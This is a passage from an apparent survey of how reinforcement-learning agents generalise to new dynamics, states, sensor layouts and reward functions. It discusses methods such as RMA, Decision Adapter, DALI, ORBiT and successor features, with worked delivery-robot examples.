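Packer and colleagues concluded that standard algorithms generalise better than specialised ones, but their results support a weaker claim. Adding EPOpt, a specialised method, to PPO improved its score in every column of the results table, and A2C beat the combination only at extrapolation. EPOpt raised PPO's interpolation score on the hopper from 40% to 81%, but brought little or no benefit on the three tasks where the agent chose from a short list of actions.

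Many of the low scores come from agents that never learned the task. EPOpt with A2C almost always failed even when the physics was fixed. The worst episodes are then largely the unlucky ones, so training on only the worst tenth and discarding the rest probably gained nothing. RL² used a recurrent network, and PPO with such a network succeeded only 27% of the time on the fixed version even without RL². This experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much inferring the context helps. Later recurrent agents trained better. In Benad and colleagues' tests, Amago scored as high when the contexts conflicted as when they didn't.

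The half-cheetahs that trained on more varied physics also moved more cautiously. They leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer strides, which made them slower but less likely to fall.

*Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) compared simulated two-legged walkers trained with PPO in either the standard environment or one with varying mass, friction, gravity and wind. Varied training reduced the return during training from 3,129 to 2,445. When the physics varied as much in the test as in varied training, agents with varied training scored 2,985 and those with standard training scored 3,229. With twice as much variation in the test, they scored 2,468 and 2,462 respectively. Both test differences are small compared with the spread between runs, so varied training gave this walker no clear advantage, although it did help on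 average across five tasks.

Zhao and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which a second process disturbs the agent in the way expected to do the most harm. This sometimes improved generalisation but often reduced it. The second process altered only what the agent observed, so the result is weak evidence about training against worst-case changes in physics.

### Giving the policy the context

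The most common way to give a policy a known context is to append it to the state, as if it were one more sensor reading. The corridor example shows why this can be awkward. A single network layer with inputs $x$ and $c$ computes

$$w_1 x + w_2 c + b,$$

so a change in $x$ has the same effect on the output, $w_1$, at every steering strength. But the right command is $-x/c$, so the effect of $x$ ought to depend on $c$.

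A network with more layers can work around this. Suppose the controls are either normal or reversed ($c = 1$ or $-1$) and the robot stays within a metre of the centre. The formula $1 - |x + c|$ then gives the right command, and a network needs only two simple hidden units to compute it. The formula fails further from the centre. At two metres to the left with normal controls, it gives 0, so the robot goes straight when it should steer right with a command of 2.

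A hypernetwork is a network whose outputs are the weights of another network. In the corridor, it could take $c$ as its input and output the weight $-1/c$, which the policy would multiply by $x$. Beukman and colleagues use this idea in what they call the Decision Adapter. They insert a small extra network $A$, the adapter, between two layers of an ordinary policy, and a hypernetwork $H$ generates the adapter's weights from the context. If $h$ is the signal passing between the two layers, the adapter changes it to

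$$h' = h + A\big(h;\, H(c)\big).$$

Suppose the rest of the policy turns a signal of $x$ into a steering command of $-x$, which is right for normal controls. For normal controls, the hypernetwork can set the adapter's single weight to 0, which leaves the signal unchanged. For reversed controls, it can set the weight to −2, which changes the signal to $x - 2x = -x$ and the command to $+x$. The two contexts share the rest of the network, so experience in one can improve the policy in the other.

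Beukman and colleagues compared this design with a state-only policy, a policy with the context appended to its input, and two earlier methods, cGate and FLAP. The cGate method multiplies the policy's internal features by numbers computed from the context, while FLAP generates only the final layer. All the agents used the same learning algorithm and roughly the same number of adjustable parameters.

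In the first task, an agent had to hold a moving point near zero while the context determined how its actions pushed the point. Beukman and colleagues trained the agents at context values of −5, −1, 1 and 5 and tested them at 201 values between −10 and 10. The state-only policy failed, as expected, because negative values reverse the effect of an action. All the context-aware methods did reasonably well, and the Decision Adapter learned fastest and scored highest, including outside the training range. In a version with two context values, the Decision Adapter again came first, appending the context came second, and FLAP did poorly.

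On CartPole, where only the length of the pole varied, appending the context worked about as well as the adapter. When Beukman and colleagues added one irrelevant number to the context, which was always 1 in training and always 0 at test, performance changed little. With more such numbers, the policies that used appended contexts or cGate became sharply worse, while the adapter still performed well with 100 of them, much better than the appended-context policy with 20. The results were similar on a four-legged robot of varying mass, and when the irrelevant numbers varied slightly around 1 in training and 0 at test.

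This test is harsh because the irrelevant numbers all change together to a value the agent has never seen. It reflects a real difficulty, though, because engineers often can't tell which measurements affect the dynamics. The mechanism is fairly clear for an appended context. An input that is always 1 adds a constant to each unit in the first layer, and training adjusts the rest of the network to that constant. When 100 such inputs drop to 0, their contributions disappear at once. This doesn't explain why the hypernetwork copes better, since it receives the same numbers. Beukman and colleagues credit the separation of state from context.

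Benad and colleagues tested the Decision Adapter in their 2026 comparison, which covers reversed controls and swapped controls, where the command for one motor goes to another. The adapter scored 0.75 on tasks with overlapping contexts, 0.04 more than appending the context, and 0.77 on the other tasks, 0.03 more. On the other tasks, this gain is small compared with the advantage of appending the context over domain randomisation.

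The adapter takes longer to train for the same number of steps. When the context measurement is noisy, its performance also falls to about the level of a policy with the context appended to the state. Biedenkapp notes that appending the context can require very different training settings from those that suit the state alone.

### Inferring the context from recent movement

In the corridor, one step of steering reveals the steering strength. A robot that starts at $x = 1$ and steers with $a = -0.8$ might end up at 0.6. It moved by −0.4, so the strength is $-0.4/-0.8 = 0.5$, and a command of $-0.6/0.5 = -1.2$ will take it to the centre. If it hadn't steered, it would have learned nothing about the strength. A real robot has noisy sensors and many unknown settings, so it needs more than one step of history.

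*RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) applies this to a four-legged robot. It has two training phases, both in a simulator.

In the first phase, the simulator gives the policy information that a real robot would not have. Seventeen numbers $e_t$ describe the environment, including friction, the payload and the strength of the motors. An encoder $\mu$ compresses them into eight numbers $z_t$, which Kumar and colleagues call the extrinsics, and the policy chooses its action from the state $x_t$, the previous action and the extrinsics:

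$$z_t = \mu(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t, a_{t-1}, z_t)$$

The action is a target position for each of the robot's 12 joints. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, with a reward for walking forward at up to 0.35 metres per second and penalties for wasted effort, hard impacts and slipping feet. When the full penalties applied from the start, the simulated robot learned to stand still, so Kumar and colleagues began with small penalties and raised them gradually. They also made the variations in mass, friction and motor strength harder as training went on.

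In the second phase, a new network $\phi$, the adaptation module, learns to estimate the extrinsics from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

$$\hat z_t = \phi(x_{t-50}, a_{t-50}, \dots, x_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

This is ordinary supervised learning, because the simulator can supply the correct $z_t$ for every moment. The main difficulty is choosing the data. If the robot walked using the correct extrinsics, the data would contain only smooth walking, and the module would not be trained on stumbles. Kumar and colleagues therefore made the simulated robot walk using the module's own estimates, starting before the module had been trained. They paired the resulting histories with the correct $z_t$, retrained the module and repeated the process.

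The seventeen numbers are unavailable on the physical robot and no longer necessary. The adaptation module updates its estimate ten times a second, and the policy uses the latest estimate to issue joint commands a hundred times a second. Neither network is trained further. Kumar and colleagues also tried a single policy that took the whole history as input. It produced an unnatural gait and performed poorly in simulation, and the robot's onboard computer could run it only ten times a second.

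The eight extrinsics need to contain only what the policy uses to choose its action, so the module doesn't have to identify friction or payload separately. Likewise, in the corridor, a slippery floor and a weak steering motor both reduce $c$, and the robot can steer correctly using $c$ alone, without identifying the cause.

The robot walked on sand, mud, hiking trails, tall grass and a dirt pile without failing in any trial. It succeeded in 80% of trials on piles of cement and pebbles, and in 70% when walking down stairs on a hiking trail. These rates are for the whole system, including the policy's training on rough simulated ground. That training was enough by itself for concrete and wooden floors.

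RMA needs a simulator that can supply the correct physical settings. Other methods need only records of movement, because they train the context estimate to improve predictions. In the corridor, no model can predict the next position accurately from $x$ and $a$ alone, so a summary of the history that improves the prediction must contain information about $c$. *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains its summary to help predict both the next state from the current one and the earlier state from the later one. The summary also improved the generalisation of agents that don't plan with a model.

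Benad and colleagues' own method combines this kind of inference with a hypernetwork. An encoder summarises recent movements in eight numbers, and the hypernetwork turns them into adapter weights shared by the dynamics model, policy and value estimate. Only the prediction error trains the encoder and hypernetwork, so the reward can't distort what they learn about the dynamics.

A policy with an inferred context appended to its input scored 0.71 on overlapping tasks and 0.72 on non-overlapping ones. Randomly blanking parts of the history during training and keeping the encoder's outputs on a fixed scale raised these scores to 0.73 and 0.75. Adding the shared hypernetwork completed the method and raised them to 0.76 and 0.80, slightly above the Decision Adapter, which received the true context. In contexts held out from training, the full method beat domain randomisation by 58.1%, a policy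 with the true context appended to its input by 11.5%, and the Decision Adapter by 4.6%.

The full method earned higher returns than the simpler version, although its summaries contained less information about the context. In one task, the context consisted of an object's mass and whether the controls were reversed. The summaries distinguished the two control directions but represented different masses similarly. The same behaviour works reasonably well for most masses, so the policy loses little when the encoder discards information about mass.

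*AdaRL* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2022) builds this selectivity into its method. The method learns a graph of which variables affect which others, together with a few numbers that capture how environments differ. The policy needs only the numbers that affect the reward, either directly or through parts of the state that influence it now or later. In a new environment, the agent estimates those numbers from a few samples and uses them as inputs to a policy that needs no further training. If engineers have to collect the samples before the test begins, this is not quite zero-shot generalisation.

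Biedenkapp describes a method that infers only the aspects of the context that matter for the states the policy will pass through. Its first tests were in small simulations, but he cites a later demonstration in which the approach helped policies generalise on physical robots.

### Outside the training range

Domain randomisation assumes that the test dynamics resemble the training dynamics and that one policy works well for all of them. Worst-case training guarantees a minimum return only if the true dynamics are in the set that engineers chose for training. When the dynamics were absent from training, a policy that is given the context has to respond sensibly to values it has never received. If the context is inferred instead, the policy also depends on an encoder that has never processed movements produced by those dynamics.

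In the corridor, the two policies can fail in different ways. Suppose the training strengths run from 0.5 to 1.5. The state-only policy still uses $a = -0.8x$. The context-aware policy has learned the correct response $-x/c$ within that range, and beyond 1.5 it extrapolates linearly, as many neural networks do. The table gives the share of the error left after one step, with a minus sign for an overshoot.

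| Steering strength | State-only policy | Context-aware policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (in range) | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1.5 (in range) | −0.20 | 0 |
| 2 (outside) | −0.60 | 0.11 |
| 3 (outside) | −1.40 | 1.00 |

At a strength of 2, both policies still work, but the context-aware one works better. At 3, the state-only policy overshoots further at every step until the robot hits a wall. The context-aware policy stops steering, and at higher strengths it would steer the wrong way. Measuring the strength accurately doesn't prevent this, because the policy never learned what to do with a value that high.

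*Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* measures this decline. Röder and colleagues started from DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy on imagined episodes. Their version, DALI, adds an encoder that infers the context from a short window of observations and actions. They compared DALI with DreamerV3 under domain randomisation and with two versions that received the true context.

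In one task, the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup. Gravity ranged from 4.9 to 14.7 metres per second squared in training, and either from 0.98 to 4.9 or 14.7 to 19.6 in the extrapolation tests. The string's length varied in a similar way. In the other task, a two-legged robot walks under varying gravity and motor strength. Within the training range, every method scored between 0.92 and 0.97. Outside it, the scores were as follows.

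| Agent | Ball and cup, numerical inputs | Ball and cup, images | Walker, numerical inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| True context (better of two versions) | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| DALI (better variant for each task) | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.78 |

DALI's advantage over domain randomisation on the ball task was 88% with numerical inputs and 96% with images, but its score with numerical inputs fell from 0.95 in the training range to 0.37 outside it. When only one of the two settings was out of range, it scored 0.68. Runs also varied a lot, and outside the range a randomly chosen DALI run beat a randomly chosen domain-randomisation run only slightly more than 60% of the time. On the walker, DALI's gains were small, and with images it scored 0.76, compared with 0.78 for an agent that received the true context. The walker's state may already reveal most of the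 context, and measuring predictive headroom could check this.

Surprisingly, an agent can perform better with an inferred context than with the true one. Röder and colleagues suggest that agents given the true context overfit to the values they trained on. DALI's estimates may also combine settings usefully. When Röder and colleagues altered the most influential of its eight context numbers, the imagined ball swung faster and on a shorter string, as if gravity and string length had both changed. A pendulum's timing depends on the ratio of string length to gravity, so a new pair of values can produce a familiar swing.

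Beukman and colleagues' adapter did well at up to twice the largest context value from training, but their first task makes this easier than it sounds. In the task's simplest form, a larger value of the same sign makes each push stronger without changing its direction, so the direction the agent learned to push in still works. The adapter did worse when the training contexts covered too narrow a range, because it overfitted to them. It still worked with contexts on a scale two or three times larger than in training, but not orders of magnitude larger.

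Engineers can widen the training range, but this makes a state-only policy more cautious on ordinary floors, as happened in the corridor when the worst-case set was extended to include a strength of 3. A context-aware policy can in principle avoid this by learning a separate behaviour for extreme floors and keeping its usual behaviour on ordinary ones. Kumar and colleagues state that RMA's training should cover whatever the robot will encounter, and they trained it with friction from 0.05 to 4.5 and payloads of up to 6 kilograms on a 12-kilogram robot.

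Even so, their simulator contained no sinking ground, obstructive plants or stairs. Mud and tall grass may affect the legs much like extra weight or friction, in which case the eight extrinsics could represent them well enough. Stairs also require the robot to place its feet correctly, and it can't work out where the next step is from estimates of friction or weight. This may be why stairs had the lowest success rate.

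## What happens when the agent meets new states or a new state encoding?

The physics is the same on stairs as on flat ground, but stairs put a walking robot into positions it never encountered in simulation. A delivery robot has a similar problem in a building with an unfamiliar floor plan.

### States the agent could have reached

Suppose the robot starts every training run at the loading bay and has learned to take the north corridor. The south corridor was also open, so the robot could have gone there and may have done so early in training. But no policy could have taken it into a corridor behind a door that stayed locked throughout training.

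Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide states into three kinds. On-policy states are those the trained agent normally visits. Off-policy states are those another policy could reach from the same starting points, and unreachable states are valid states that no policy could reach. They call good performance in off-policy states "interpolation" and in unreachable states "extrapolation", although these words usually refer to settings such as friction.

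Only unreachable states give a clean test of generalisation, because an agent may have visited any of the others while exploring. An agent that stores a separate table entry for every state and action could learn to act well in all reachable states just by visiting them, but it would learn nothing about unreachable ones, such as a corridor behind a locked door.

Witty and colleagues rebuilt the Atari game Amidar so that they could edit its states. The player walks along a grid of 88 line segments and earns points the first time it covers each one, and the episode ends when one of five enemies touches it. The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return of each action from the screen. After training, the researchers kept the rules the same but started the agent in states that training could never have produced. For example, they filled in a few segments, added a segment, removed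 or shifted enemies, or moved the player's starting position.

In one case, filling in a single segment before the game began put the player slightly closer to finishing the level but cut the agent's reward by about a factor of ten. With segments filled in or a new starting position, the agent often stood still and ended the episode without covering a single segment. The altered games weren't much harder to learn. Agents trained with filled segments earned 77% of the original agent's normal score, and those trained with random starting positions earned 90%.

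The network also overestimated its return in off-policy and unreachable states, while in normal play its errors were small and roughly balanced between overestimates and underestimates. Agents that began each training episode with 50 random actions scored almost twice as high when started in unreachable states. This fits the argument in *Explore-Go* (2024) that training in more of the reachable states also helps in unreachable ones.

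In a separate experiment, Witty and colleagues changed how the enemies move. They treat this as a different problem from new starting states, because an agent that starts in an unfamiliar state may later reach a familiar one, where its old policy still works. If the dynamics have changed, the old policy may be wrong even in familiar states. The results support this distinction, because the agents that performed best from new starting states were not consistently the best at learning the new enemy movements, even after the researchers retrained the later layers of the agents' networks.

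### Easier versions of familiar games

An agent's score may fall in a new situation because the game has become harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) therefore made most of their changes simplify the game in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Their benchmark, HackAtari, has more than 224 variations of Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari overwrites values in the console's memory while a game runs. A newer library, *JAXtari* (2026), rebuilds Atari-style games in a form that researchers can edit directly.

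Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games. The standard agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames and received no further training. About 130 people took part in a parallel study of 15 games, with one variation each. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and the variation for another 15.

The table groups seven of the variations by what they change. Each entry gives the score in the original game, then the score in the variation. IMPALA is an algorithm that trains an agent on many copies of a game at once, and its agent used a more complex network than most of the other agents.

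| Change | Variation | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Boxing, player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Appearance | Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| States | Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| States | Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
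| Dynamics | Pong, opponent freezes after its shot | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Dynamics | Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Dynamics | River Raid, firing restricted | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 | 2,407 → 13,223 |

The Freeway variation would count as a change of states if the definition of the state included each car's speed.

None of the three kinds of change is consistently the most harmful. A new colour ruined PPO's performance in Boxing as thoroughly as a new maze did in Ms. Pac-Man, but in Breakout, colouring the blocks red instead of the paddle and ball did PPO no harm. Blüml and colleagues didn't match the variations for difficulty, so we can't tell from the scores which kind of change is worst in general.

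The changes differ more clearly in whether the old behaviour remains correct. Changing the colour of a boxer's shorts doesn't change which punches are best. In Pong, returning the ball still wins points, but trained agents tend to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball. This method fails when the paddle freezes. In Ms. Pac-Man's new maze, the agent must still eat dots and avoid ghosts, but it needs new routes. In River Raid, the agent needs new behaviour because it can shoot only at unavoidable obstacles and has to dodge the rest.

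People improved clearly on 13 of the 15 games, while even IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of them. This comparison overstates the difference somewhat. The people all played the original first, so some of their improvement may come from practice, and they could keep learning during the test while the agents could not. They were also beginners with plenty of room to improve. In the altered Pong, PPO's score of −15 was close to theirs. Still, the people's results suggest that most of the variations were no harder than the originals, so added difficulty does not easily explain the drops in the agents' scores.

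### Noise-free practice in Pac-Man

*The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2025) found that training the agent in the altered game isn't always the best remedy. The study used 60 versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, which varied in layout, the behaviour of the ghosts or the opponent's paddle, and the amount of random noise in the dynamics. With noise, a game can jump to a position that no legal move would produce.

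For each comparison, one agent trained in the noisy game and another in the noise-free game, and both were then tested in the noisy game. The agent trained without noise often did better. The same happened when ghosts that moved at random during training teleported during testing. The main experiments averaged the results of 500 agents, each trained for 1,000 episodes.

The versions include three Pac-Man mazes, but each comparison used the same maze in training and at test. The experiment therefore tested changed dynamics, not changed appearance or unfamiliar layouts. The noise only rearranges transitions among the states that Bono and colleagues listed for the original game. At test, the agent had to make good decisions in reachable states, some of which it might rarely have visited.

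The main experiments used agents that store their estimates in a table. These agents can't apply what they learned in one state to another, so they depend on having visited the right states. When the agents trained with and without noise had tried much the same actions in the same states, the one trained without noise usually did as well or better, perhaps because clearer feedback made the values easier to learn. When they had tried different ones, the agent trained with noise tended to do better. Bono and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.43 for Pac-Man, but given how they define the two quantities, its positive sign would mean the opposite of this pattern, so the comparison of group averages is better evidence.

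With unlimited practice, an agent trained in the test game should catch up, so the result is probably about how quickly an agent learns. It doesn't show that an agent needs no experience of the states it will meet.

### Reusing what the agent knows about an object

A new building may also contain more people than the robot met in training. An ordinary network has a fixed number of inputs, each with its own weights. If it receives three people's positions in three slots, it has to learn separately for each slot to brake when a person is directly ahead, and it has no slot for a fourth person.

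Object-based networks apply the same small network to every object and then combine the results. The robot can therefore apply what it learns from one person to all of them, and the order in which the objects are listed doesn't matter. Relational networks also represent relations between objects, such as the distance from a person to a trolley. Graph networks do this with a computation for every ordered pair of objects, so 10 objects need 90 computations and 20 need 380.

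Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, use a cheaper representation. They choose one object as an anchor, usually the player, and give the position of every other object relative to it:

$$\Delta p_i = R\,(p_i - p_{\text{anchor}})$$

Here $p_i$ is the position of object $i$, and $R$ rotates the coordinates to match the direction the anchor is facing. The same transformation applies to velocities. In their Atari games $R$ has no effect, so the formula subtracts one position from the other.

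If the delivery robot is at metre 8 of a corridor and a person is at metre 10, the person is 2 metres ahead. The input is the same if they are at metres 38 and 40, so the robot doesn't have to learn to brake separately in each place. The network can also recover the distance between any two other objects by subtracting their relative positions. If the person is 2 metres ahead and a trolley is 5 metres ahead, they are 3 metres apart.

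Derstroff's group built an agent called ORBiT by feeding these positions into a transformer, a network that can use information about all the objects when representing each one. Across 13 Atari games, ORBiT scored 1.10 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. The same transformer with absolute positions scored 0.54, less than an agent that learned from pixels (0.69). On HackAtari variations, ORBiT lost 4% of its score and the version with absolute positions lost 30%. Both versions received the same objects, so using objects was not enough on its own to produce ORBiT's results.

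Blüml and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with other object-based agents. Recolouring River Raid cut the pixel-based PPO agent's score from 16,186 to 368, but an agent given object masks fell only from 7,948 to 7,638. In Pong with the frozen opponent, the agent with masks fell only from 18 to 12. The masks didn't help in Kangaroo, where the player can score by punching enemies or by climbing to her baby. When the enemies were removed, one masked agent's score fell from 8,425 to 0, while people's scores rose from 460 to 2,431. The agent could presumably still tell where everything was, but had never learned a reliable way to score without enemies. These results are not directly comparable with ORBiT's 4% because the studies used different sets of games and measured the loss differently.

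Blüml and colleagues cite earlier agents whose policies were logical rules about objects, and which transferred to environments with different numbers and types of objects. Derstroff and colleagues report that ORBiT copes with unseen numbers of distractors in Tag, a game of catching a moving target. But distractors are relatively easy to handle because the agent should ignore them, whereas a second target would force it to decide which to chase first.

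How the network combines objects also matters. Suppose it gives a person close to the robot a danger score of 1 and everyone else 0, then averages the scores. With one person close by, the average is 0.25 in a group of four and 0.05 in a group of twenty, so a policy that learned to brake above 0.2 would fail to brake in the larger group. Adding the scores avoids this, but if distant people got small scores instead of 0, a large crowd of them could make the robot brake. ORBiT also takes an average, but its transformer can first pass information about the nearby person to the other objects' representations, so it can learn to avoid the problem, though the design doesn't guarantee it.

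Relative positions work only if the anchor exists and can be identified at every step, and their advantage depends on choosing an anchor that matters for the decision. The list of object types is fixed before training, so a new type has no code. The representation also discards the anchor's absolute position. If the delivery robot has to slow down near a lift shaft that isn't on its list of objects, it will receive the same input beside the shaft as in an open corridor. Derstroff and colleagues found that losing the absolute position caused little trouble in most of their environments, because fixed objects served as landmarks.

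### Reordered, missing and added sensors

If a technician reconnects the delivery robot's sensors in the wrong order, its speed may arrive where its heading used to be. This counts as a visual change, like a switch from metres to feet, and the right way to drive stays the same. An ordinary network will still fail, because it identifies each reading by its position in the input.

Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, designed a network whose output is the same for any order of inputs, a property called permutation invariance. Each sensor reading goes into its own copy of one small network. In the tasks without images, this network has a memory and also receives the agent's previous action. It produces a key $k_i$, a list of numbers that describes how sensor $i$ has been behaving. The layer then compares each key with a set of fixed lists of numbers, called queries,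 and uses the results as weights. For query $q_j$ and sensor readings $o_i$, leaving out some scaling, the output is

$$m_j = \sum_i \tanh(q_j \cdot k_i)\, o_i$$

Suppose three sensors read 2, 3 and 1 and receive weights of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2. The output is $1.0 + 0.3 - 0.2 = 1.1$. If a technician swaps the sensors' cables, each weight moves with its reading and the sum is still 1.1. The number of outputs depends on the number of queries, so the rest of the policy receives an input of the same size however many sensors there are.

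The memory and the previous action serve to identify the sensors. A single reading of 0.3 could be a position or an angle, and the joints of a legged robot produce very similar numbers. But if a reading changes whenever the agent drives a particular motor, it probably comes from the joint attached to that motor. This is a form of context inference, where the context is which sensor supplies each input. Reordering the list of readings, like changing the lighting, leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but the agent may need some history before it can behave that way.

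Tang and Ha tested the network on a cart that has to swing a pole upright and balance it. The agent trained with five sensors in a fixed order.

| Test input | Ordinary network | Permutation-invariant network |
|---|---|---|
| Five sensors, original order | 593 | 472 |
| Five sensors, shuffled | 38 | 471 |
| Five sensors, each duplicated | 593 (trained with ten inputs) | 471 |
| Five sensors plus five noise inputs | 137 (trained with ten inputs) | 461 |

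Tang and Ha attribute the lower score in the original order to the agent not knowing which sensor is which. Their other results fit this explanation. The score was 407 when they reshuffled the sensors every 500 steps and 107 when they did so every 25 steps, since the agent repeatedly had to work out again which sensor was which. Reshuffling affected a simulated four-legged robot much less. It scored 2,576 without reshuffling and 2,053 with a shuffle every 25 steps.

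In the tests with extra inputs, Tang and Ha halved the layer's output themselves, because ten readings make a larger sum than five. Those inputs contained no useful information. If an engineer added a friction gauge to the delivery robot, the network would accept the reading, but it would not have learned to brake earlier when friction is low.

Missing inputs are harder to handle because they can remove information the agent needs. Tang and Ha cut the Pong screen into shuffled patches and found that scores fell as they removed more of them. An agent trained with 80% of the patches missing rarely won, but did fairly well once it received the whole screen. If a sensor fails, an agent with memory can sometimes fill the gap, for example by working out speed from successive positions. If it can't, the best achievable behaviour changes too, so a robot that can no longer detect people may have to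 drive slowly everywhere.

### A different body

The same approach doesn't extend directly to motors. Tang and Ha's agent accepts its sensors in any order, but its actions have to stay in their original order. An agent would have to identify shuffled actions by trying them, and Tang and Ha expect this to require feedback that includes the reward. Observing the resulting movement, without the reward, may sometimes be enough, since the agents that Benad and colleagues tested used their recent history to cope with reversed and swapped controls. Rewiring the motors changes the dynamics, but if every motor still works, the robot can move exactly as before once it knows which command drives which motor.

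A CMDP can't include bodies with different numbers of motors, because all its contexts share one set of actions. Engineers can give the policy enough outputs for the largest body and ignore the unused ones on smaller bodies. They can also apply the same small policy to every joint, so that the number of commands grows with the number of joints. Tang and Ha do the same for sensors, using one small network for all of them. They describe earlier work in which joint policies exchanged messages with their neighbours and learned to walk together.

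Neither arrangement specifies how the robot's new body should move. A four-legged robot can lift one leg and stand on the other three, but a two-legged robot has to balance at every step. Even a robot that has only lost a leg needs a new gait, and translating its sensor readings or motor commands won't turn the old gait into the new one. Tang and Ha left using a single policy to control different bodies to future work, and suggested giving that policy a reward signal so that it could adapt to changes in itself.

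## How can an agent pursue a reward it was not trained on?

If a delivery robot must now take parcels to the archive instead of reception, it can't detect the change through its camera or wheels. To choose the right destination, it needs a goal (such as the archive's coordinates), an instruction in words, a reward function that scores any state, or the rewards it receives as it works.

If the robot is given the coordinates of the right desk, it knows immediately where to go. Without them, if it gets a reward only at the handover and each of 20 desks is equally likely to be the right one, it has to try 10.5 desks on average. A reward that rose as the robot got closer would narrow the search after a few steps. Bayesian methods, which keep a probability for each possible reward, can make such a search more efficient.

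The robot also has to use the information to choose its actions. The useful methods store what the robot has learned about the building in a form that doesn't depend on one destination.

### Goals as an input

A goal-conditioned value function $Q(s,a,g)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ when the goal is $g$. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and the episode then ends,

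$$Q(s,a,g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big]$$

where $T$ is the number of steps before the reward arrives, and the value is 0 if it never does. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, and at some junction the archive is 3 steps away if the robot turns left and 5 if it turns right. The values are 0.73 and 0.59, so it turns left. If reception is 6 steps away to the left and 2 to the right, the values for that goal are 0.53 and 0.81, so it turns right. One network can learn both answers, and it may give sensible values for a desk between two that it trained on.

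Many rewards don't correspond to reaching a state. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen point out in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* that goal-conditioned methods do not reliably generalise to dense rewards, which give the agent a score at every step. Their example is a simulated robot that has to run, a task with no final position to aim for. An engineer who wants the delivery robot to save battery and keep off the polished floor can't express this as a destination either.

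### Rewards built from features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, cover more kinds of reward by describing each step with a list of features $\phi$, such as the number of letters and parcels collected. The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^\top w$$

A new task is a new set of weights $w$. The successor features $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ and then follows policy $\pi$. Since the weights don't change during a task, they can be taken outside the sum:

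$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t \phi_t\Big]^\top w = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

An agent that has learned $\psi^\pi$ can therefore evaluate an old policy on a new task with one multiplication per feature.

Suppose the delivery robot collects one trolley on each of two floors, without discounting.

| Floor | Trolley | Letters | Parcels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | B | 1 | 3 |
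| 2 | C | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | D | 1 | 5 |

The robot has learned two policies. The letter policy, trained with weights (1, 0), takes A and then C. The parcel policy, trained with weights (0, 1), takes B and then D. The new task gives 1 point for every letter or parcel, so its weights are (1, 1). On the first floor, the robot can calculate these values.

| First trolley | Policy followed afterwards | Letters | Parcels | Value in the new task |
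|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Letter policy | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| A | Parcel policy | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| B | Letter policy | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| B | Parcel policy | 2 | 8 | 10 |

Each old policy would earn 10 points. Generalised policy improvement instead chooses, at every state, the action with the highest value under any of the old policies:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

The robot takes A, since 13 is the highest value in the table. On the second floor it compares C, now worth 3, with D, worth 6, and takes D. It earns 13 points without any practice on the new task. Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy is never worse than the best of the old ones if the value estimates are exact. If the estimates are wrong by up to $\epsilon$, the combined policy can fall short by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

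Even with this guarantee, the combined policy may not be optimal. Suppose the first floor also had an empty trolley that gave access to a storeroom, where the robot could take 10 letters, 10 parcels, or 9 of each. The old letter policy would take only letters and the old parcel policy only parcels, so the robot would value the empty trolley at 10 points. It would choose A instead and miss the mixed load, which is worth 18.

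The robot can also infer the weights from rewards. If it gets 7 points for A and 4 for B, then $6w_1 + w_2 = 7$ and $w_1 + 3w_2 = 4$. The only solution is $w_1 = w_2 = 1$. With more features or noisy rewards it needs more examples, but the problem is still ordinary regression.

Successor features predict what will happen, so they depend on the dynamics. If a wet ramp made trolley D unreachable, the table would be wrong for every set of weights.

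### When the features leave something out

Now suppose the robot earns 1 point for each box of medicine. Trolleys B and C hold four boxes each, while A and D hold none, so the best plan is to take B and then C, for 8 points. The robot's features, however, count only letters and parcels. If it fits weights to the medicine rewards of all four trolleys, the closest fit gives about 0.27 per letter and 0.23 per parcel. With these weights, the robot estimates A at 1.86 and B at 0.97, then D at 1.44 and C at 0.81, so it takes A and D and collects no medicine.

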